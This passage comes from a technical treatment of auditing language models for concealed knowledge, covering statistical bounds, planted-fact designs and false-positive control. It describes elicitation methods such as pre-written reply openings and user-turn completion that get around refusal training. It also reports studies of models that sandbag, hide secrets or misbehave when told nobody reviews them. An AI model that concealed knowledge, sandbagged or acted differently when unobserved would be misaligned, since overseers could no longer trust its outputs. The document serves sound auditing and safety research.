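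A smaller model then acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and shown one exchange at a time, with or without help from an elicitation method. It had one guess each for the word and the gender, and five for the hidden instruction. GPT-4 scored the closest of the five for similarity in meaning. The table gives the results when the prompts were direct demands for the secret. The figures for the word and gender are percentages of correct guesses, and those for the instruction are average similarity scores out of 100.

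| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Plus the next words that a middle layer favours | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Plus the words most similar to the internal activity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Plus descriptions of active internal features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Plus a reply made after adding random noise to the internal activity | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
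| Plus a reply whose opening words the researchers wrote | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Plus a user's message that the model completed | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

In the last method, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, starting from words such as "Yes, it's:". Refusal training mostly concerns what the assistant says, so it may not apply when the model writes as the user.

Almost no method recovered the secret word when the prompts demanded it directly. A model can refuse such a demand without using the word internally, so methods that read its internal state have little to find. Training had also strongly suppressed the English word, and success rose notably when the researchers had the model give the word in another language. When the prompts asked for hints instead, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone and about 85% of the time with the best internal readings.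 Using the same readings from the original model, which had no secret, lowered the auditor's success. Recall for the same three words ranged from about 1% to 85%, depending on the prompt and the method, and a different form of refusal training might also have changed it.

The study's results for the word and gender models each come from 1,000 replies, but those replies cover only three words and two genders. More prompts make the estimate for those words more precise, but they don't show how well the method would work on others. If a method recovered all three words, and the three were a random sample from a longer list, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of the list it could recover would be only 37%. If it recovered 20 words out of 20, the bound would be 86%.

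*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses 20 released models that each keep a word secret, such as "ship", "salt" or "blue". Twenty is a much better number, but the words are all short and common. A random guess from the published list would be right 5% of the time, slightly more often than the auditor who saw a reply with pre-written opening words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests another method on the same three kinds of secret. Reusing them makes methods easier to compare, but also makes it easier to tune a method to a few cases.

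### A design with 100 facts

An auditor could avoid many of these problems by planting more facts and choosing them at random. The following design is hypothetical, and no published study appears to have used it.

The auditor invents 100 people and one fact about each, with 20 possible versions of every fact. One fact might be the food a man is allergic to, with 20 uncommon foods as the versions. The auditor matches the versions for length and familiarity, then writes all the questions and training documents with a blank where the answer goes. Once these are written, the auditor uses a random number generator to pick one version of each fact, and the other 19 become decoys. A colleague keeps the results hidden from the people who will try to extract the facts.

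Partial knowledge is much easier to detect with 20 versions of each fact than with two. An attacker who learns nothing will get about 5 of the 100 facts right, and has only about a 3% chance of getting 10 or more. An attacker who extracts 10 facts and guesses the rest will average 14.5, which is clearly better than chance. With two versions, the same attacker would average 55, against 50 from guessing, and even 58 correct answers would not be significant at the 5% level. The number of correct choices among 20 versions can be converted into a confidence bound, much as it can for coin-flip guesses. The decoys also provide a comparison, because a model that learned nothing would rank the true version above the other 19 only by chance.

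The auditor inserts each fact into training documents of several styles and mixes these documents with at least ten times as much unrelated text. Each fact should appear in about as many documents as an ordinary secret might. Before teaching the model to conceal anything, the auditor asks it about every fact, with the 20 options in several orders, and records which facts it has learned.

The auditor then picks half of the known facts at random and trains the model to say that it has no information about them. The auditor also trains it to give the same reply about people who appear in none of the documents, so that a denial does not reveal that the model knows something. The denials never mention any of the 20 versions, which makes the model less likely to learn to suppress one particular word. The model remains free to answer questions about the other half. If it can no longer answer them,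 the concealment training has probably damaged its memory as well.

The auditor then has to run a second possession check, because the model may have lost some of the facts it now denies. This check cannot use the elicitation methods that the auditor plans to judge. The auditor can instead give the model tasks that depend on the fact, such as choosing between two menus for the man with the allergy, one of which contains the food. The auditor can also train the model to answer honestly when the prompt contains a password, and withhold the password from the people doing the elicitation.

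Several mistakes would spoil the result:

- Some versions are more guessable than others. If peanuts are on the list of allergies, a model that knows nothing about the man may say "peanuts". A uniform draw keeps the average success of such guesses at 5%, but the auditor cannot tell whether a correct "peanuts" came from knowledge.
- The question gives the answer away. If the auditor writes the questions after the draw and one of them ends "works as an", it rules out every profession that begins with a consonant sound.
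- The facts hint at one another. If the auditor plants a man's nationality and his birthplace, extracting one helps an attacker guess the other, and the two no longer count as separate tests.
- All the documents share a theme or format. The fine-tuning may then leave a trace that would not exist for an ordinary secret, and recall will look too high.
- The auditor removes facts from the test after seeing which ones the elicitation missed. The possession check has to settle the list before elicitation starts.
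- The auditor makes the draw after looking at the model. In the worst case, the auditor names as the secret whichever version the model already ranks first, and a model that has never seen any of the documents appears to know all 100 facts.

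## Turning correct guesses into a bound with a stated confidence

After the attack, the auditor counts the attacker's correct guesses and rules out every value of epsilon that would make that many correct guesses very unlikely. Privacy researchers have proved that this works whether the audit trains many models or only one. With a small change, the proof for one model also covers the design with 100 facts, where the attacker picks the planted version of each fact out of 20.

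### Training many models

The older kind of audit tests a single canary. The auditor trains many models, half of them with the canary and half without, and the attacker says "in" or "out" for each. The definition of differential privacy applies to any set S of outcomes, so let S be the set of models for which the attacker says "in". The definition then becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

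Solving this for epsilon gives the formula introduced earlier.

Suppose the auditor trains 100 models with the canary and 100 without it. The attacker says "in" for 60 of the models with the canary and 5 of those without it. If we ignore delta, which is usually tiny, the ratio of the two rates is 12, and its natural logarithm is 2.48. The auditor then replaces the observed rates with confidence limits.

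*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard procedure. The auditor assigns half of the 5% chance of error to each rate and calculates its limit by the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. In the example, a true-positive rate below 49.7% would produce 60 or more hits less than 2.5% of the time, and a false-positive rate above 11.3% would produce 5 or fewer false alarms less than 2.5% of the time. The ratio of these limits is 4.4, and its natural logarithm is 1.48, so the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least 1.48.

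About four-fifths of the drop from 2.48 to 1.48 comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, which five false alarms are too few to measure well. If the auditor trained 1,000 models of each kind and saw the same rates, the bound would be about 2.16. But even 200 training runs are far too many for a large language model, and they would test only one canary.

### Training one model

One shortcut is to plant many canaries in one model and treat each as a separate trial. Researchers had tried this before 2023, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), but nobody had shown that the resulting confidence limits were valid. The Clopper-Pearson method assumes that the guesses are independent, and they are not, because they all come from the same model.

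Steinke and colleagues solved this problem with the following procedure:

1. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train one model.
3. Give every canary a score that tends to be higher if the model trained on it. The score might come from how much training lowered the model's loss on the canary.
4. Guess "in" for a fixed number of the highest scores and "out" for a fixed number of the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
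5. Compare the guesses with the coin flips and count the correct ones.

They proved a limit on how large this count can be. Suppose that training is differentially private with a delta of zero, and that the attacker makes r guesses. Then the chance of getting at least v of them right is no greater than the chance of at least v heads in r tosses of a biased coin, where each toss comes up heads with probability

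e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

This limit can't be lowered in general, because some procedures reach it. In the drug survey described earlier, for example, someone who takes every answer at face value is right three-quarters of the time, which is the most the survey's epsilon allows.

Suppose the attacker makes 100 guesses and gets 85 right. If every guess had a 78% chance of being correct, 85 or more would be right about 5% of the time, so 78% is the lowest accuracy the auditor cannot rule out. Setting e^ε/(e^ε + 1) equal to 0.78 gives an epsilon of about 1.25. The observed accuracy of 85% would give 1.73.

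A positive delta adds a correction to these probabilities. Steinke and colleagues show that this correction is at most 2mδ, where m is the number of canaries. With 1,000 canaries and a delta of one in 100,000, the correction is at most two percentage points, and usually much less.

### Why independent coin flips are enough

The proof treats the trained model as fixed and bounds what someone who has seen it can infer about the coin flips. Before training, each canary has an even chance of being included in the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a canary was included, given the trained model, depends on how likely training was to produce that model with the canary and without it. Differential privacy limits the ratio of those two likelihoods to e^ε, so the probability cannot exceed e^ε/(e^ε + 1) or fall below 1/(e^ε + 1).

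Steinke and colleagues then go through the canaries one at a time, supposing for each that the attacker already knows the results of all the earlier coin flips. Because the flips are independent, the canary's starting probability is still one half, and the same limit applies. Every guess therefore has at most an e^ε/(e^ε + 1) chance of being right, however the earlier guesses turned out and even if the scores are strongly correlated.

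The calculation could give a badly wrong bound if the flips were not independent. If an auditor flips one coin to decide whether to include all 100 canaries or none, an attacker who learns nothing from the model and always guesses "in" will be right about all 100 in half of such audits. In those audits, the auditor would report an epsilon of at least 3.49 for a model that may leak nothing. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) calls random assignment the key statistical assumption of both kinds of audit. An auditor who did not assign the records has to correct for that another way.

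### Choosing how many guesses to make

Declining to guess can raise the bound. Suppose that 48 of the 85 correct guesses were about the 50 canaries with the most extreme scores, and the other 37 were about the 50 with middling scores. An attacker who guessed only about the first group would get 48 right, and the bound would be 1.99 instead of 1.25, even with half as many guesses.

The auditor has to choose the number of guesses before seeing the results, because trying several numbers and reporting the highest bound partly selects for luck. Steinke and colleagues did this in their experiments and acknowledged that it lowers the true confidence. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues asked them which numbers they had tried, but learned only that the numbers were between 10 and 1,000 (*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, 2025).

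Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection in simulated audits where they knew the true value. When the auditor picked the best threshold after the fact, up to 19% of the supposed 95% bounds were above that value. They also reran published audits. In their version of Steinke and colleagues' experiment, the usual method gave a lower bound of 0.55 for a model with a proved epsilon of 1, while the best valid method gave 0.36. When the proved epsilon was 8, the valid bound was 13% lower than the usual one. Valid methods tend to be overcautious, so selection doesn't explain all of the difference.

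An auditor can choose the number of guesses fairly in several ways. An auditor considering only two numbers can calculate the bound for each at 97.5% confidence and report the larger. In the example, this lowers the bound modestly, from 1.99 to 1.84. As a default, Dorseuil and colleagues suggest dividing the canaries into five parts, choosing the number of guesses on one part, and calculating the bound on the other four at 99% confidence. The auditor repeats this until each part has been used once to choose the number, then reports the largest of the five bounds.

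### How the number of guesses limits the bound

Even a perfect score on 100 guesses supports only a limited claim. If each guess had a 97% chance of being right, an attacker would get all 100 right about 5% of the time. The auditor therefore cannot claim an accuracy above 97% with 95% confidence, and the bound on epsilon cannot exceed 3.49. With r guesses, the highest possible bound is roughly ln(r/3) when r is at least 20. To show that epsilon is at least 8, an auditor would need about 8,900 guesses without a mistake.

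The following table gives the highest 95% bound for different numbers of guesses. The last column is for secrets with 20 possible versions.

| Guesses, all correct | In or out | One of 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 3.14 |
| 15 | 1.51 | 4.45 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 4.77 |
| 100 | 3.49 | 6.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.81 | 8.75 |

Four correct in-or-out guesses out of four would support no claim, because someone tossing a coin would get all four right about 6% of the time.

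These limits come from the size of the audit, so a low bound from a small audit is not evidence that a model leaks little. An auditor can use the limits to work out how many canaries to plant.

### Guessing among many versions

In a privacy audit, the attacker can also guess which of several records the model was trained on, as with the sets of canaries described earlier. *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses this game with sets of k canaries and lets the attacker skip some sets.

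Steinke and colleagues' argument needs only one change to cover this game when delta is zero. Before training, each of the k versions has a probability of 1/k. By Bayes' rule, the probability of version j given the trained model is the likelihood of that model under version j, divided by the sum of its likelihoods under all k versions. Differential privacy requires each of the other k − 1 likelihoods to be at least e^(−ε) times the likelihood under version j. The probability is therefore at most

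1 / (1 + (k − 1)e^(−ε)) = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

This is also the limit on the attacker's accuracy. With two versions, it reduces to the earlier formula. It also matches a result Steinke and colleagues proved for a canary the auditor includes with probability 1/k. The step from one guess to many is the same as before, because the auditor draws the version of each fact independently.

To convert an accuracy a into epsilon, the auditor solves for epsilon:

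ε ≥ ln((k − 1) · a / (1 − a))

Suppose an attacker correctly picks the planted version of 40 out of 100 facts, each with 20 versions. The lower 95% limit on the attacker's accuracy is 31.7%, and the formula gives an epsilon of at least 2.18. Using the observed accuracy of 40% instead would give 2.54. If the attacker picked only 10 correctly, the bound would be about 0.1.

For the same leak, the bound is much higher when each fact has 20 possible versions than when it has two. With 20 versions, an attacker who gets 40 out of 100 right has probably extracted about 37 facts and guessed the other 63, and the bound is 2.18. If each fact had only two versions, the same attacker would get about 68 right, and the bound would be 0.38. Both are valid lower bounds, but 2.18 is much closer to the true leakage of a model that has revealed more than a third of its secrets.

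The bounds for two versions and for 20 both apply to replacing one version of a fact with another, while many published privacy guarantees apply to adding or removing a record. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a guarantee of epsilon for adding or removing a record implies a guarantee of twice epsilon for replacing one.

### What the bound means for a planted secret

The proof assumes nothing about the kind of model, the training method or the attack. An auditor can therefore apply it to facts planted in an ordinary language model and extracted by any form of elicitation. The auditor still has to draw the versions independently, hide the results from the attacker, and fix the number of guesses in advance.

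The auditor must also count every planted fact, even those the model didn't learn. In the 100-fact design, the auditor first checks which facts the model knows. A model that learned nothing would still prefer the correct version of about 5 facts by luck. If the auditor kept only those 5, an attacker who asked the model for its preferred version would get all of them right. The auditor would then report an epsilon of at least 3.14 for a model that knows none of the secrets. Facts that pass the check can be used to measure recall, but not to calculate epsilon.

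An epsilon of at least 2.18 means that, for at least one fact, some result of the audit is about nine times as likely with one version planted as with another. This bound applies to the fact as a whole. If the training data contains ten documents about each fact, changing a fact means changing all ten, so the epsilon for a single document could be as low as 0.22.

Ordinary training has no proved upper bound on epsilon. The true value may be extremely large or infinite, so it is impossible to tell whether 2.18 is most of the leakage or a small part of it.

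For a concealment audit, the share of facts extracted is more useful than epsilon. If the attacker either knows a fact or picks one of the 20 versions at random, an accuracy of at least 31.7% means the attacker extracted at least 28% of the facts. The auditor can use such a lower bound on elicited disclosure to calculate the concealment gap. Epsilon remains useful when an attack detects faint traces of a secret without clearly recovering it.

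### Why audits of a single model fall short

With 5,000 canaries, Steinke and colleagues obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for image classifiers with proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) examine the causes of such shortfalls in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* They describe three procedures that have no privacy guarantee at all, but that an audit with a single run would usually fail to expose:

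- The first procedure publishes one randomly chosen record from its dataset. That record is fully exposed, but one correct guess is too few to support any bound. If the attacker also guesses about the other records, its accuracy falls towards 50%.
- The second publishes its whole dataset with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise publishes nothing. An auditor who runs it once will probably see nothing.
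- The third takes a list of zeros and ones and reports only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knew every entry but one could work out the missing entry. The auditor decided all the entries at random, so an attacker who sees only the report can do no better than chance.

Epsilon describes privacy for the worst record and the worst output, against an attacker who knows everything else. Keinan and colleagues conclude that an audit with one run instead measures how well a typical output protects an average record from an attacker with partial knowledge. They identify the interference in the third example as the main obstacle. This interference limits how much an auditor can gain by adding canaries, because more canaries reduce the role of luck but can make each one harder to detect.

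Since the concealment gap is itself an average, interference is the part of this problem that matters most for a concealment audit.

The bound also depends heavily on how much access the auditor has. Steinke and colleagues' bounds of 0.7 to 3.5 came from an auditor who could watch every step of training and insert artificial updates. Liu and colleagues audited image classifiers using only the finished model. They trained a second network to predict the score each image would get if the classifier had never seen it, then looked for images that scored well above the prediction. This raised some bounds by up to a factor of three, but most were still between about 0.1 and 0.5. Even these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Liu and colleagues tried many numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound.

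### Improvements that depend on known noise

Private training adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Several recent methods get much higher bounds by using what auditors know about this noise. In a simple case, a procedure publishes one number, which averages 0 without a certain record and 1 with it, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best strategy is to guess "in" whenever the number is above 0.5, which is right 69% of the time.

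An auditor who knows nothing about the noise can convert an accuracy of 69% into an epsilon of only 0.8. If the auditor knows the noise is Gaussian, the same accuracy implies that the average outputs with and without the record are one standard deviation apart, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.4 when delta is one in 100,000. This epsilon is larger because it reflects rare outputs that reveal a lot. An output above 4.9 is more than 80 times as likely with the record as without it, but occurs only about once in 20,000 runs even with the record. An auditor who runs the procedure a few hundred times will probably never see one, and has to infer the risk from the shape of the noise distribution.

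*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) builds this knowledge into a general theory. It treats each coin flip as one bit and training as a noisy channel that carries the bits to the attacker. If the attacker recovers the bits with fewer errors than the channel should allow, the privacy claim is false. Xiang and colleagues found that Steinke and colleagues' bound was loose for Gaussian noise, even after careful tuning. They obtained tight bounds by describing the channel with a full curve of possible error rates instead of a single epsilon and delta. Mahloujifar and colleagues also use such a curve.

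Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep each canary's score instead of reducing it to a guess of "in" or "out". At every training step, their auditor measures how far the noisy update points in the direction that the canary would push the model. The canary's score is the sum of these measurements and is approximately Gaussian. The auditor fits one bell curve to the scores of canaries that were in the training data and another to the scores of those that were not, then finds the lowest epsilon consistent with both. For an image classifier with a proved epsilon of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with about 4.7 from Mahloujifar and colleagues' method and about 3.3 from Steinke and colleagues'.

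These gains do not carry over to secrets planted in an ordinary language model. Ordinary training adds no Gaussian noise, and the scores from an elicitation attack could have almost any distribution. An auditor who assumed a bell curve might report rare, severe leaks that never happen. Most concealment auditors also cannot watch each training step. Better attacks and the use of many versions do carry over, because neither depends on the noise.

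### Secrets in a model's writing

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested whether language models leak a secret while writing about something else. It reports raw counts, which can be turned into bounds on epsilon. It also illustrates how easily an auditor can overestimate the amount of evidence.

Each model received a secret word in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message, and was told not to mention the word or hint at it. It was then asked for a short story. The 15 secret words included "violin", "patience" and "invoice". The model certainly has access to the word, since the word is in its prompt as it writes. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

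In another version, Holtzman and West told the writer to avoid every theme, image or word associated with the secret. The table gives the number of correct guesses in both versions. Some totals are below 420 because of technical failures.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 333 of 420 (79.3%) | 112 of 420 (26.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 328 of 420 (78.1%) | 105 of 420 (25.0%) |
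| DeepSeek V3.2 | 326 of 420 (77.6%) | 199 of 419 (47.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 296 of 420 (70.5%) | 109 of 420 (26.0%) |
| Grok 4 | 267 of 418 (63.9%) | 125 of 412 (30.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 169 of 379 (44.6%) | 78 of 372 (21.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 176 of 420 (41.9%) | 37 of 420 (8.8%) |

No story contained the secret word. With "violin" as the secret, one model described an old stringed instrument and a woman drawing a bow across it. When the researchers gave models a word without asking them to keep it secret, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models, so the instruction to keep the word secret usually reduced the leakage. For Opus, accuracy was 78% with or without that instruction.

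#### Accuracy below chance

An accuracy far below 50% also shows that information is leaking, because the limit applies to how often a guesser can be wrong as well as how often it can be right. If a story contained no trace of the secret, the guesser would be right about half the time. In the second version, the guesser was right about GPT-5.4 only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its answers would have given an accuracy of 91.2%.

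The models produced this pattern by writing about something conspicuously different from the secret word. When Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. The guesser chose the other story because it was looking for a resemblance to the word. Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 avoidance stories in a lighthouse. The one story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room, so a reader who saw all 15 could identify that secret from the missing lighthouse.

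An auditor who intends to reverse a guesser's answers has to say so in advance, or else test for both high and low accuracy and divide the 5% chance of error between them. Holtzman and West took the second approach, using two-sided tests.

#### Fifteen words or 420 trials

The 15 words form 105 pairs. Holtzman and West tested each pair with both words as the target and with the stories in both orders, which makes 420 trials. Reversing the order was sensible because some models strongly preferred whichever story came first. But each version of the test had only one story per word, so every story appears in 56 of the 420 trials. If one story reveals its secret, it can produce dozens of correct answers.

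Trials with the same target word clearly tend to succeed or fail together. Each word was the target in 28 trials, and in the first version GPT-5.4 got all 28 right for "entropy" and all 28 wrong for "bracket". If the trials were independent and each had a 42% chance of success, the chance of getting all 28 wrong for a given word would be about one in four million.

A common formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information, is

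n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With 420 trials in groups of 28, a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 114 effective trials, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 29. If all the trials for a word always agree, 15 remain. The formula does not account for each story also appearing as the wrong answer in trials for other words, so it may still overstate the effective number of trials.

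Holtzman and West's significance tests treat all 420 trials as independent. On that assumption, Llama's 333 correct answers give a 95% lower bound of 1.14 on epsilon. With 15 independent secrets, the same accuracy would mean about 12 correct out of 15, and the bound would be 0.24. The defensible figure is probably between the two.

For GPT-5.4's avoidance stories, reversing the answers gives 383 correct out of 420 and an apparent bound of 2.05. With 15 independent secrets and one two-way guess each, the bound could be at most 1.51, even if every guess were correct. At a similar accuracy, about 14 correct out of 15, it would be 0.95.

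The weaker results are no longer significant after this adjustment. Sonnet's 70.5% corresponds to about 11 correct out of 15, which a random guesser would equal or beat 6% of the time. GPT-5.4's 41.9% corresponds to about 6 out of 15, which is consistent with random guessing, although Holtzman and West report it as significantly below chance.

There is still good evidence that the leakage is real. Holtzman and West repeated the first version with 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list and with 15 words chosen by each model. Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored at least 60% on all three lists. Scores were lower on the random nouns than on the original words: Llama fell from 79% to 66% and Sonnet from 71% to 60%. Distinctive words like "violin" are probably easier to recognise in a story than ones like "panel" or "processing", so the scores for the original list may overstate how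 much models leak about ordinary secrets.

Measured leakage also depends on which model reads the stories. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

An auditor could easily collect a large enough sample, because the secret is in the prompt and testing a new one requires no training. For each of 100 stories, the auditor would draw a word at random from a list of 20, and the guesser would see only that story and choose one word from the list. Each story would then be an independent trial. If the guesser picked the right word 40 times, the auditor could claim an epsilon of at least 2.18. If all 100 guesses were right, the lower bound would be 6.44.

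## Keeping false positives under control

Confidence bounds protect an auditor against chance errors, but other problems can also make an audit report concealment that isn't there. Before trusting a result, the auditor has to consider the audit's false-positive rate, which is how often the same procedure would report concealment if the model were hiding nothing.

A model that hides nothing may state everything it knows, or it may not know the facts at all. The concealment gap already accounts for the first case, because the auditor subtracts an upper limit on how much the model discloses by default. Most false alarms occur when a model appears to know something it doesn't.

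### Where false alarms come from

Lucky guesses are the easiest to handle, because the auditor can calculate how many to expect. The calculation is wrong if the attacker makes uncounted attempts. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) test adapters, which are small sets of added weights that make a model describe its own hidden behaviour. They sample five replies to each question and count a success if any reply describes the behaviour. If each reply had a 10% chance of matching by luck, this rule would give a success rate of 41%.

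If a model is told to answer a two-option question incorrectly, its wrong answer reveals the right one. Dingeto found that a readout of internal activity could score 98.5% on such questions by detecting which option the model was about to choose and picking the other. The readout did no better than chance in a test that ruled out this shortcut. Dingeto's own method therefore uses more than two options, and it still works when calibrated on honest answers and applied to deceptive ones.

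An auditing model may also answer from its own training data, for example when it has to find out what a censored model is hiding about the Tiananmen Square protests. The auditor can measure this effect by running the auditing model without the other model's replies, and then count only the improvement from adding them. Dingeto made a similar comparison on open-ended trivia questions. The readout picked the concealed answer 74% of the time, but a method that used only the text of the candidate answers picked it 68% of the time, so most of the readout's success needed no access to the model's internal state. Testing with invented facts avoids much of this problem, because they aren't in any auditing model's training data.

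A model under pressure to reveal something may make something up. Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their adapter with an older kind on seven models with hidden behaviours and a control model with none. Across all eight models, 59% of the older adapter's replies and 29% of the new adapter's confidently described a wrong behaviour. Independent raters found a smaller difference, with the older adapter inventing behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as the new one. For two of the hidden behaviours, at least 99% of the older adapter's replies were inventions. An auditor who didn't know the truth would have had no obvious reason to doubt these hundreds of confident reports.

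Writing the opening words of a reply can have the same effect. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave when told in their instructions that nobody would review the replies, along with five control models that always behaved well. One misbehaving model left out safety warnings, so the researchers started its replies, and those of its control, with phrases such as "the real reason I skip the safety warning". Across ten prompts of this kind for each pair, the controls appeared to reveal the bad behaviour about as often as the models that had it. The technique worked well in the secret-elicitation study described earlier, where the auditor could check a specific answer, such as the user's gender, but a general confession is much weaker evidence.

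Finally, elicitation can improve a model's real abilities. In the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors trained models on a single correct worked answer and looked for a jump in their scores. One benign model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and a trusted reference model gained 10 on reasoning tasks. The study used the same 10-point margin to qualify a model as a sandbagger. Training could also raise a real sandbagger's score by more than it had hidden. One sandbagger scored 13 points higher on computer-security challenges when given its password, but about 35 points higher after training on one example.

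Planted facts are safer in this respect. A worked example about one invented person cannot teach the model what another is allergic to.

### Why nobody can observe the null hypothesis

The obvious way to measure a false-positive rate is to run the audit on many models for which the null hypothesis is true. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this is impossible for a deployed model. They consider a related claim, in which a newspaper wants to prove that a developer trained a model on one of its articles. A membership inference attack finds that the model predicts the article suspiciously well. To convince a court, the newspaper has to show that the attack would rarely say this about a model that had never seen the article:

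false-positive rate = Pr(attack says "member", given that the model trained without the article)

This probability is about what could have happened in training, so estimating it would require training the model many times on the same data without the article. Outsiders usually don't know the data or the exact procedure, and repeating the training would be too expensive.

The newspaper needs to average the false-positive rate over models trained without the article. If it instead tests the attack on the one available model, using other articles that the model cannot have seen, it averages over articles. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this fails completely. Suppose a model trained without the article has an even chance of predicting it well anyway, but always predicts the comparison articles badly. The attack would wrongly flag half of all such models as trained on the article,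 but the newspaper would measure a false-positive rate of zero, however many comparison articles it used.

The same problem is harder for a concealment auditor, who needs to compare the suspect model with one that is identical except that it hides nothing. If any secrets came from ordinary training, nobody knows which data to remove to produce that comparison model.

### Ranking a fact drawn at random

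Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the fact at random, so that the auditor doesn't need to know how training might have turned out. Before training, someone draws the fact uniformly from a set of N alternatives. After training, the auditor ranks all N by how strongly the model favours each one, and raises an alarm only if the planted fact is in the top k. If the model is independent of the draw, the probability of a false alarm is at most k/N.

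The proof has four steps:

1. Take any model that is independent of the draw, and rank the N alternatives. For that model, the ranking is fixed.
2. At most k alternatives can be in the top k places.
3. The planted fact is equally likely to be any of the N alternatives, so the chance that it is one of those k is at most k/N.
4. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models that training could have produced.

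When the planted fact ties with an alternative, the auditor has to rank the planted fact lower. Otherwise, if a model gave them all the same score, the planted fact would count as first and the auditor would raise an alarm every time.

The test also reduces false alarms caused by a model's quirks. A model may have an odd preference for one of the alternatives, but this causes a false alarm only if the draw happened to pick that one.

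Suppose the newspaper adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article it publishes. If the model ranks the true identifier 1,000th out of the billion possible ones, the probability of it ranking that high by luck is at most one in a million. Ranking a billion identifiers would take a lot of computing, so the newspaper could instead draw 9,999 others at random and compare the true one with those. If the true identifier came first, the probability of that happening by luck would be at most one in 10,000.

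If an auditor prefers to make the model write the identifier out, every prompt is another chance to get it by luck. Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of a lucky match is at most approximately the number of prompts divided by the number of plausible outputs. A thousand different prompts would produce the right nine-digit identifier by luck in at most about one in a million audits. For a planted allergy with only 20 possible versions, ten prompts that each produced a different food would include the right one half the time.

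#### When publishing a fact spoils the test

The bound fails if the draw can affect the model other than through training on the text being tested. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still favour "Harry Potter", because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites all use the name, and the rank test will wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the books. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues recommend planting meaningless random strings where people are unlikely to read or repeat them, such as in a web page's hidden code.

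This failure matters less for a concealment audit, which tests whether a model knows a fact, regardless of which document taught it. A model that learned Harry Potter's name from Wikipedia does know the name. The auditor has to guard against positive results that don't come from the model's knowledge, for example because a question was worded after the draw or the auditing model had seen the list of answers.

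The rank test can establish only possession, so the auditor still has to measure default disclosure.

#### Exposure, or rank in bits

Privacy researchers often convert the rank of a canary into bits and call the result its exposure:

exposure = log₂(N) − log₂(rank)

Each additional bit of exposure halves the share of alternatives that rank at least as high. Among a billion identifiers, the top-ranked one has an exposure of 29.9 bits and the 1,000th has 19.9. The probability of reaching b bits by luck is at most 2^(−b), so a false-positive rate of 5% requires about 4.3 bits and a rate of 1% about 6.6. A fact with 20 possible versions can reach at most 4.3 bits, which only just meets the 5% standard, so the auditor needs several such facts to make a stronger claim.

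Even a canary that the model has never seen has some exposure. Jagielski (2023) calculates in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a random ordering gives a median exposure of 1 bit and a mean of about 1.44 bits. The mean is higher because a few canaries rank very high by chance. An average exposure of 1.4 bits is therefore not evidence of leakage.

Jagielski also connects exposure to epsilon. Suppose an attacker says "member" for everything that the model favours more than the median canary. The true-positive rate is 50%, because half the canaries are above the median. The false-positive rate is the share of unplanted alternatives above the same point, which is about 2 to the power of minus the median exposure. Putting both rates into the usual formula gives

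ε ≥ ln(2) · (median exposure − 1)

A median of 5 bits would imply an epsilon of at least 2.8, but a median of 1 bit would imply nothing about epsilon. As with other estimates of epsilon, the auditor has to replace the measured rates with confidence limits and allow for repeated copies of a canary.

### Benign control models

The auditor cannot use the rank test unless someone drew the facts at random before training. Without that random draw, auditors usually compare the model with benign controls, which are similar models known not to be hiding what the audit tests for. A good control matches the audited model in everything except the suspected hidden information, much as the versions of a planted fact match in length and familiarity.

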